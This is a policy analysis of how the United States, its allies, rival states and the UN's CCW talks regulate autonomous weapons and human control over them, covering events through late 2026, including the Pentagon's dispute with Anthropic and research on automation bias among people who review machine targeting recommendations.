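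The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement and use the weapon with care. Operators and commanders must understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the field, and what an enemy might do to them. A commander may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. If the designers had tested the munition only over open country, the commander would have trouble justifying a launch over a town.

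The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not as reducing risk as far as possible. It does not set a number, so the people who approve a weapon also decide how many mistakes they can accept. Its definition of failure includes human error, confusing controls and enemy decoys as well as faulty code, so a program manager cannot dismiss an unintended attack as the operator's problem.

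### Senior review and the weapons that skip it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

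In the first review, reviewers look mostly at the design and the plans for testing. They ask whether the design allows human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. By the second review, the developers must have shown that trained people can use the weapon lawfully, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. Lawyers examine the weapon in both reviews.

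A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, mission or setting can require a new approval. This requirement would cover an engineer's rewrite of the munition's software, but it is less certain to cover changes that occur as software keeps learning in the field, because nobody decides to make each one.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
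- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by stalling an engine.

The ship's gun is therefore exempt from the review, while the munition over the town has to pass both stages. The first exemption covers far more weapons than the others, and it depends on a person selecting the targets, not on how well that person can judge them. A drone is semi-autonomous whether its operator accepts every suggestion within a few seconds or studies each target for an hour.

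Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on design, testing and legal review. The department's acquisition guidance must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A commander may not start using an exempt weapon in a way that would have required approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the review, so the testing requirements remain. The waiver provision includes no expiry date.

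The public has no way to check how well any of this works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by Congress's research service, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review since 2012. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to comment on individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave a similar answer in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Some secrecy is reasonable, since an approval could reveal what a weapon can do, but the department could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming any weapon. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the review stops bad weapons or whether hardly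 any weapons reach it.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Unlike the directive, which governs weapons, joint targeting doctrine governs the staff who decide what to attack. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but it is less binding than an order because commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require them to.

The revision approved in April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These statements are predictions and do not authorise anyone to use such a system now. A new autonomous weapon would still need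 whatever approval the directive requires.

Even so, doctrine shapes what staffs train for and what the services ask industry to build. If planners expect AI to initiate actions, they may design a headquarters with too few people to do the work any other way. The monitoring role would then exist before anyone had decided how much monitoring is enough.

The same document warns against this, telling the military to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The passages that Bloomberg quoted set no minimum time for checking a targeting recommendation. The document also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update,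 but the public cannot judge its strength without seeing the text.

### The presidential memorandum and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It binds the defence secretary and the heads of other national security agencies, and it replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the subject. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that.

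The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. The 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The memorandum describes the new version only in general terms. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it must fit a policy of faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers". AI must also be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator could meet that definition by reviewing strikes after they happen and changing a setting for later ones, even if the operator had no way to stop any of the strikes reviewed.

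The memorandum's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, and has little to do with targeting. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting rights in these areas. The memorandum mentions civilians in war zones only in its introduction, which refers to precise operations that minimise harm to them. It also orders standard methods for testing national security AI and a separate policy on governing its use. Those orders could cover targeting software that the directive leaves out.

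Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including errors that begin with a targeting recommendation. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident, because an accident could lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace.

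### The dispute with Anthropic

While the Pentagon was revising its own rules, it was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, over limits on the model's use. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

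The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the administration told agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge temporarily blocked both measures without settling the dispute, according to Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026), which relays CBS News reporting.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed more about who should set the limit than about what the Pentagon was doing at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon said a human was already in the loop for critical decisions, but it did not want a company to decide, through a contract, what a commander could lawfully do.

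The Pentagon's position has a good democratic argument behind it. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a supplier should not be able to switch off a commander's tools during a battle. The June memorandum addresses the second point by requiring contracts or other means to prevent any company from disabling a system the military depends on. The argument would be stronger if the law set a firm limit, but "any lawful use" could include fully autonomous weapons, since the directive permits them after review and no rule of IHL plainly forbids them. Anthropic also knew its model's weaknesses better than most commanders could.

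OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control. How much protection this gives depends on whether the contract fixes those requirements as they stood at signing or follows later changes in policy. In the second case, the Pentagon could change the limit by revising Directive 3000.09, without negotiating with OpenAI.

### Faster approvals and a command for autonomous weapons

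On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic systems for all the services. The last new command of this kind was Space Command, in 2019 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a nominee to lead the command and 1 October for the command to begin operating.

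The command does not exist yet. The president can create it and notify Congress afterwards, but the Senate must confirm its commander. Its special powers over budgets and purchases may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests. Congress was still negotiating the annual defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

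The command's testing power deserves attention because its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An organisation judged by how many drones it delivers has a reason to pass them in tests. Under the current directive, the Pentagon's director of operational testing oversees the standards for these tests, and that oversight will matter more if the command tests its own weapons.

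Counter-drone weapons show how pressure for speed can affect reviews. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September requires lawyers to finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. Under a corrected version from November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

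Delay is dangerous when drones are flying over a base, and some of the reviews probably duplicated each other. But under the memo, an official has to do more to reject a request than to approve it, because a rejection requires a signed explanation sent up the chain. An official who doubts that a system can tell a hostile drone from a hobbyist's may find it easier to approve the system for a limited time.

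### Britain, France and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a June 2022 policy statement from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. The second option is close to the "policy loop" that Wood defends, and it would let a British commander launch a munition she could not recall if she had set its limits well. The ministry has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Because it counts setting limits as human involvement, that position still allows weapons that select and attack targets without real-time supervision.

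In November 2024 the ministry turned its general principles into internal orders, in a document called JSP 936. The orders cover AI throughout British defence, including software that does not fire weapons, and make senior officers in each part of the organisation responsible for how their staff use it. This gives Britain a firmer basis than the United States has for regulating AI that chooses targets, which was the subject of a Financial Times report in June 2026. However, much still depends on how the word "context" is interpreted. An analyst with 200 recommendations to check needs to know how many she may approve in an hour, and the British phrase does not set a limit.

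French governments have rejected lethal weapons that act entirely outside human control, but in 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee accepted "partially autonomous" ones, which can identify and attack targets within limits set by a commander. The committee is advisory, so its conditions bind the armed forces only where the minister or the military command adopts them. In practice, the French and British positions are closer than their wording suggests, because both allow a machine to choose among targets within limits set by people.

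NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles for responsible use, including lawfulness, traceability and clear human responsibility. Members made a political commitment to the principles, and each country applies them to its own forces. The alliance can set conditions for the systems it owns, which since 2025 have included a version of Maven, but it cannot discipline a member's pilot or analyst for ignoring the principles.

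### China, Russia and Israel

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The best-known statement of its position is a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks that separates "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, hardly any would, and an engineer could avoid the category by adding an off switch or freezing the software so that it cannot learn.

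According to the same paper, people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The munition over the town is not acceptable by this standard, because nobody can recall it. It is not unacceptable either, because it attacks a particular kind of target and does not learn. The paper states a diplomatic position and doesn't show what orders Chinese officers receive.

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, and Russian diplomats have described parts of it abroad. The diplomats accept that people must keep control and that the official who orders an attack is responsible for it, but they leave the form of control to each state. Control could mean limiting how long and where a weapon operates, or being able to switch it off. Russia has not published a review process that outsiders could use to check its weapons.

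Israel also publishes no general policy on autonomous weapons, but its military has described a rule for people who use targeting software. In 2024, responding to reports about a system called Lavender, it denied using AI to identify people as militants and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. On paper, this requirement is one of the more specific national ones, because it specifies what analysts must do with a target that software suggests.

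Reported practice is very different. The Lieber Institute article recounts that Lavender produced tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war, and that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each. Commanders reportedly allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking member of Hamas. If those reports are right, the written duty to examine each target gave little protection, since nobody can independently check a person's identity in 20 seconds. A comparison of written rules, such as the one below, can therefore make armed forces look more careful than they are.

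| Country or body | Human role required | When people exercise it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | During design, approval and use, with no fixed moment | Senior Pentagon officials and the chain of command |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets | Before use, by setting limits, or during use, by supervising | The Ministry of Defence, through internal orders |
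| France | Human command of lethal weapons, and no fully autonomous ones | When commanders set the task and its limits | The minister and the military command |
| NATO | Clear human responsibility for AI | Throughout development and use | Each member, and NATO for its own systems |
| China | Power to suspend an "acceptable" weapon | At any time during use | No published mechanism |
| Russia | Human control in a form the state chooses | Before or during use | The defence ministry, with no published review |
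| Israel | Independent examination of each target by an analyst | Before an attack | The military itself |

Every enforcer in the table belongs to the government or armed force whose conduct is in question. This is normal for military rules, and insiders can see secret evidence that outsiders cannot. But it also means that a ministry that wants a weapon quickly decides whether it has met its own standard.

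### Lighter rules for the software that finds targets

Most of these policies are about weapons, but much of the software that suggests targets for them falls outside the definition of a weapon. If a drone's own computer points out possible targets to its operator, Directive 3000.09 treats the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. The drone does not need the senior review, but developers must test it and design it to allow human judgement. If a program at headquarters points out the same targets, the directive may not apply, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

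The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need. A lawyer could argue that Maven is part of a weapon system when it chooses the munition and sends the coordinates. But Maven is more naturally read as an information system that serves many weapons. On that reading, the detailed tests required for a small armed drone do not apply to Maven, even though it can influence thousands of strikes.

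Looser rules do cover such software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply to AI generally and require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A 2021 memo added six tenets, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on how 10 AI projects were following the memo. Some of these projects automatically identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had at least started to follow the memo, but officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use.

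The review covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, so it cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. A more telling finding is that the office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. A project manager who fails to follow a tenet has therefore not clearly broken an order.

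The September counter-drone memo explicitly distinguishes weapons from sensors. A gun that shoots down drones gets a legal review within 10 days, while a passive sensor, which isn't a weapon, avoids extensive review. This is reasonable for a microphone that alerts a guard to look up, but harder to defend if the sensor's report turns the gun towards an aircraft and the operator has a few seconds to decide.

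CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition of a weapon system so that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as one in its own right. The change could bring the full senior review to software that makes those decisions itself. Maven would count as semi-autonomous and skip that review as long as a person formally selects each target, but its developers would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and screen design.

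One reason to keep the rules for support software lighter is that developers may update it every few weeks, and a two-stage review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would leave analysts using old versions with known faults. Another is that a person can catch the software's mistakes before a weapon is used. The second reason holds only if that person has the time and information to do so, and the American rules for targeting software set no minimum for either. Without deciding whether Maven is a weapon, the Pentagon could cap the number of recommendations an analyst handles in an hour or require her to open the original image before approving one.

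## What have governments agreed about human control?

In 2019, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons, which the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reprinted in its yearbook. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they set no minimum level of human control.

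The governments belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its protocols cover subjects including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In 2023 the members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon, and the meeting finished in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

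The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which carries an AFP report, gave the number of countries that agreed as 128 and noted that the text was not yet public. More than two dozen delegations discussed it the following week. An automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what they thought they had gained and lost since earlier drafts. The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives a full earlier version to compare with their accounts. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

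### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand. It also counts if people use it only to destroy objects, so the description could cover vehicles that destroy mines.

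The September version uses the words "is capable of". Hours before the group adopted it, in den Bosch said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript of that afternoon. A system's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on them. On his reading, a ship's defence gun with an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even if the crew approves every shot, and a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the definition by marketing it as an aid to the operator. Many weapons already in service therefore count, although the definition does not ban any of them.

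In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which affects weapons sent against several targets at once. He said it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of target and the weapon determines which members of the class to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This helps clarify the case of the brigade whose drones arrive to find that an enemy tank formation has scattered, which the American directive leaves uncertain. Drones that attack any nearby tank of the right model would meet the definition, but drones that can only pursue the vehicles the brigade identified probably would not.

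His explanation is on the record but is not part of the definition. Ireland and Colombia both said later work should draw on the explanation, but governments that dislike it could argue that they agreed only to the paragraph. The definition is also provisional, since the draft allows governments to modify it later or exclude certain types of system.

### The words for the human role

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This wording lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances, but it does not settle whether an officer may launch a munition that nobody can recall.

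The wording was still in dispute in 2026. The Lieber Institute describes sharply divided opinions at the March session, where the United States proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care". A commander acts in good faith if she honestly believes that the attack is lawful, and with care if she takes reasonable trouble to find out. She could meet both standards and still launch a munition she cannot recall, because the phrase describes her conduct and does not require her to retain any power over the weapon.

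The adopted text kept the word "control". Delegations from the United States, Brazil and Norway all described the text as recognising the need for "control and human judgment", and the American delegate praised the paragraphs that explain it. But governments differ on what control requires. Italy said people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that shares Turkey's view could say that the commander exercised control when she chose the area and the time limit, before the munition took off.

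Human Rights Watch reports that the final agreement also refers only to IHL, where earlier versions had referred to all international law. In den Bosch's own phrase was "international law applicable in armed conflict", which a lawyer could read a little more broadly. Either way, the narrower scope matters most outside war, where human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had warned that police forces might acquire autonomous weapons built to attack people.

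### What states must do and what they should do

The December draft listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing what the law requires and giving due regard to ethics.
- Restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.
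- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use.
- Ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures resemble the limits that the ICRC has proposed but are less strict. They set no maximum duration or area, so a nine-hour flight could satisfy them if the army concerned thought nine hours acceptable. The "and/or" in the fourth measure means that a munition that destroys itself when it runs out of fuel complies even if nobody can recall it.

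The draft used "must" mainly for duties to hold people accountable and to investigate possible violations. Its prohibitions used the word "prohibited". The draft was not a treaty, so its wording could not by itself bind a state. Turkey made the same point about the September text, adding that each "must" reflected only duties a state already had. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so in its view some of the duties might not apply to it.

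| Subject | Wording in December 2025 | Adopted text, as delegations and observers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL | "Prohibited" | Restrictions kept |
| Use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited | "Prohibited" | Removed |
| Human judgement and control | "Needed" | Kept, with the qualifications described above |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | "Should" | Their accounts do not settle it |
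| Deactivation or self-destruction | "Should" | Their accounts do not settle it |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | "Should" | Removed |
| Legal review of a weapon | "Should", in addition to existing duties | "Must", on Turkey's account of the text that afternoon |
| Legal review after significant modification | "Should" | Removed |
| Understanding a weapon's capabilities and effects | "Should" | Kept in some form |
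| Holding individuals accountable | "Must" | Measures on accountability kept, but their exact wording is unclear |
| Accountability cannot pass to machines | Stated as a principle | Kept |

Without the rule about mission parameters, an army could let a drone extend its own search beyond the area its commander had assessed. For example, a drone sent to attack rocket launchers in one valley might learn from a day of flying that launchers are often hidden in the next valley, and start searching there. The commander's judgement about who was in the first valley would not protect people in the second. Norway said this measure and others had not reached "sufficient maturity". Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. A version of the rule had been in the draft for more than eight months, so lack of time is a weak reason for dropping it.

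Indiscriminate attacks remain unlawful even though the elements no longer ban effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Panama's delegate pointed out that the elements cannot alter existing duties under international law. But commanders and engineers no longer have a sentence that applies the duty to avoid indiscriminate attacks to autonomous weapons in particular. The ICRC had said in August that governments had to keep that sentence.

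Other cuts affected what developers would have to show about a weapon. A July 2026 draft required these systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version. The December draft, however, does not contain those words. It asked states to ensure that people could anticipate a weapon's effects and understood its limits, and in den Bosch said the final text still required understanding. Requiring only understanding is a lower standard, because a commander can understand that a drone is unreliable, for example that it confuses tractors with tanks a third of the time.

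Some protections had been dropped before the last week. The December draft would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC wanted to limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and noted in August that earlier drafts had included such a restriction but that it was gone. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning, but a weapon with the bus in its target profile may attack it in the afternoon. The July draft also contained no ban on weapons that target people, and governments did not add one.

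### Accountability stays with people

According to the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The ICRC told the September preparatory meeting that the adopted report affirmed this principle for decisions involving the use of autonomous weapons. Neither a commander nor her government can therefore avoid responsibility for a reckless launch by saying that the drone picked the target.

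The principle rules out one excuse but does not identify who should be held responsible when everyone involved took reasonable care and the weapon still killed civilians. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argued in a March 2026 statement on this part of the draft that real accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is too sweeping as a claim about governments, which can pay compensation for harm caused by a weapon that nobody could stop, but it is stronger as a claim about blame.

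Dropping traceability weakens accountability in a more practical way, because investigators depend on a system's records. France acknowledged that experts still had to determine how accountability would work in practice, and Mexico said it had wanted stronger provisions on traceability and accountability.

### The argument over binding law

By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership. A month earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate based on the group's draft.

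Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand wanted shared obligations that would last. A treaty would also be harder to change than a ministry's own directive, though governments would still have to police their own forces under most of the proposals. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, as ThePrint reported, that technology would overtake governments if they waited. By September some supporters of a treaty were losing patience. The ICRC's delegate stressed that the group had completed its task and that governments should now write the instrument.

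Russia replied that existing law applies in full. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions, said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Greater accuracy might spare civilians in some attacks, but existing law does not settle how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision.

The United States emphasised that legal and technical work was unfinished. It wanted small groups of specialists, voluntary exchanges between states about their practice, and more time to explain how existing rules apply. The exchanges could be useful, but each government would choose what to disclose.

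Turkey objected in principle to a binding instrument and told the group that the group's work should not become a step towards one. It also rejected any reading that would restrict legitimate research or oblige companies to share source code and training data. India did not reject a treaty outright, but it asked for more deliberation, warned against stigmatising new technology and said countries face different security threats. China called for a mandate that everyone could accept. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge what kind of instrument might follow.

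Singapore's objection is harder to answer. It accepted that many people would regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said a treaty could hardly be effective without the states that build and use the most capable weapons. Waiting for those states, however, would probably let them decide when negotiations begin. A treaty without them would still bind the countries that joined, whose armies will buy autonomous weapons too, but it would not protect a town attacked by a country that had not joined.

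### The November 2026 conference

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and was scheduled to end on the 20th, but ran into the early hours of the 21st. Before it began, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays the Associated Press.

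The conference decides by consensus, so a few objectors could stop the proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that participants settled on "develop" instead.

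Governments have agreed a mandate that gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. As Anews explains, the group may recommend a binding protocol or a political declaration. A single determined government could prevent either. Because the mandate uses the verb "develop" rather than "negotiate", a delegation can help write the text and later deny that it ever agreed to a treaty. "Negotiate" would have signalled that governments were bargaining over terms they meant to adopt.

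Still, the experts, who had worked since 2023 on elements of an instrument, must now produce the instrument itself. The conference's Swiss president said they would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The critics are right that the mandate contains no commitment to binding law, but it does more than renew the old one, and several supporters of a treaty had said they would not accept a simple renewal.

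### Votes in the General Assembly

The United Nations General Assembly in New York decides by vote, so objectors cannot block a resolution as they can in Geneva. Its resolutions express political support and do not bind states. On 6 November 2025, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes it as a call to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

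In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, said 163 states had used it to call for negotiations on an instrument, seven more than voted for the committee's resolution the year before. Support for starting negotiations is wide, but the 163 states might not all sign a binding treaty, because "instrument" can mean something weaker.

### Software that only recommends targets

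The September text does not cover systems that only recommend targets. Its definition requires a system that can identify, select and engage a target, so the measures on human control do not apply to a program that only ranks buildings for an analyst. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explanation by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), likewise treats software that draws an operator's attention to objects, but cannot respond to them, as assistance to a human.

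Whether a system falls within the definition depends on how it is engineered. In the 2020 American exercise, the system alerted a rocket launcher after soldiers had confirmed the tank. If an operator could switch off the confirmation step and let the system fire, a lawyer could argue that the software and launcher together were already capable of attacking autonomously. They would fall outside the definition if the design always required a person to press a button, even if that person saw only a label and had ten seconds to respond.

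Because of the exclusion, the December draft's request that states reduce automation bias "as much as possible" applied only to autonomous weapons. It would not have covered the software used by an analyst who approves a machine's recommendations all day, even though she is at least as exposed to the bias as someone operating an autonomous weapon.

Governments had reason to draw the line there, because the CCW regulates weapons and they had taken three years to agree on a definition of one kind. They would have struggled to add intelligence databases and planning tools. Another set of resolutions, on AI in the military domain, is broad enough to include targeting software and offers a possible route to regulating it. The First Committee approved one in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use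 of AI* reports, but it does not create binding rules for such software. The general rules of IHL still bind the analyst and her commander, but no international agreement specifies how many recommendations she may check in an hour or what evidence she must see before approving one.

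## How well do people check what a machine recommends?

To set a sensible limit on how many recommendations an analyst may check in an hour, an army would need to know how many of a machine's mistakes people catch, and how that changes when they are rushed, tired or badly informed. Psychologists have studied these questions since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with soldiers.

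### What a check is worth

Suppose software sends an analyst 100 cues, and 10 of them are wrong. She rejects 3 of the wrong cues and, by mistake, 5 correct ones. Of the 92 she approves, 7 (7.6%) are wrong, compared with 10% if she had approved everything. Her review prevents 3 wrongful attacks and loses 5 genuine targets, and 7 wrong cues now have human approval.

The other rows of this table change her circumstances. All the figures are invented.

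| Review of 100 cues, 10 of them wrong | Wrong cues caught | Good cues rejected | Cues approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| The analyst above | 3 | 5 | 92 | 7.6% |
| The same analyst in a hurry | 1 | 2 | 97 | 9.3% |
| Check against a separate sensor | 8 | 18 | 74 | 2.7% |
| Check against a sensor with some of the same blind spots | 4 | 18 | 78 | 7.7% |
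| Rejecting every second cue | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |

Time and workload affect how many mistakes she notices. If the number of cues rises to 300 and she catches one wrong cue in ten rather than three in ten, her wrong approvals rise from 7 to 27.

The separate sensor classifies four objects in five correctly, which makes it less accurate than the software's cues. It still helps a great deal because its mistakes are independent of the software's, and it contradicts 8 of the 10 wrong cues. But suppose half of the wrong cues also mislead the sensor, as the irrigation pipes misled both of the drone's cameras. The sensor then contradicts only 4, and the approvals are no more reliable than the analyst's own. Showing her the software's image a second time gives her even less independent evidence.

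The example leaves out everything the software didn't flag. If the software missed a real rocket launcher, the launcher is not among the 100 she checks, so checking them more carefully would not help her find it.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors, such as approving a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, such as overlooking a launcher the machine did not flag.

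*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for each of six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

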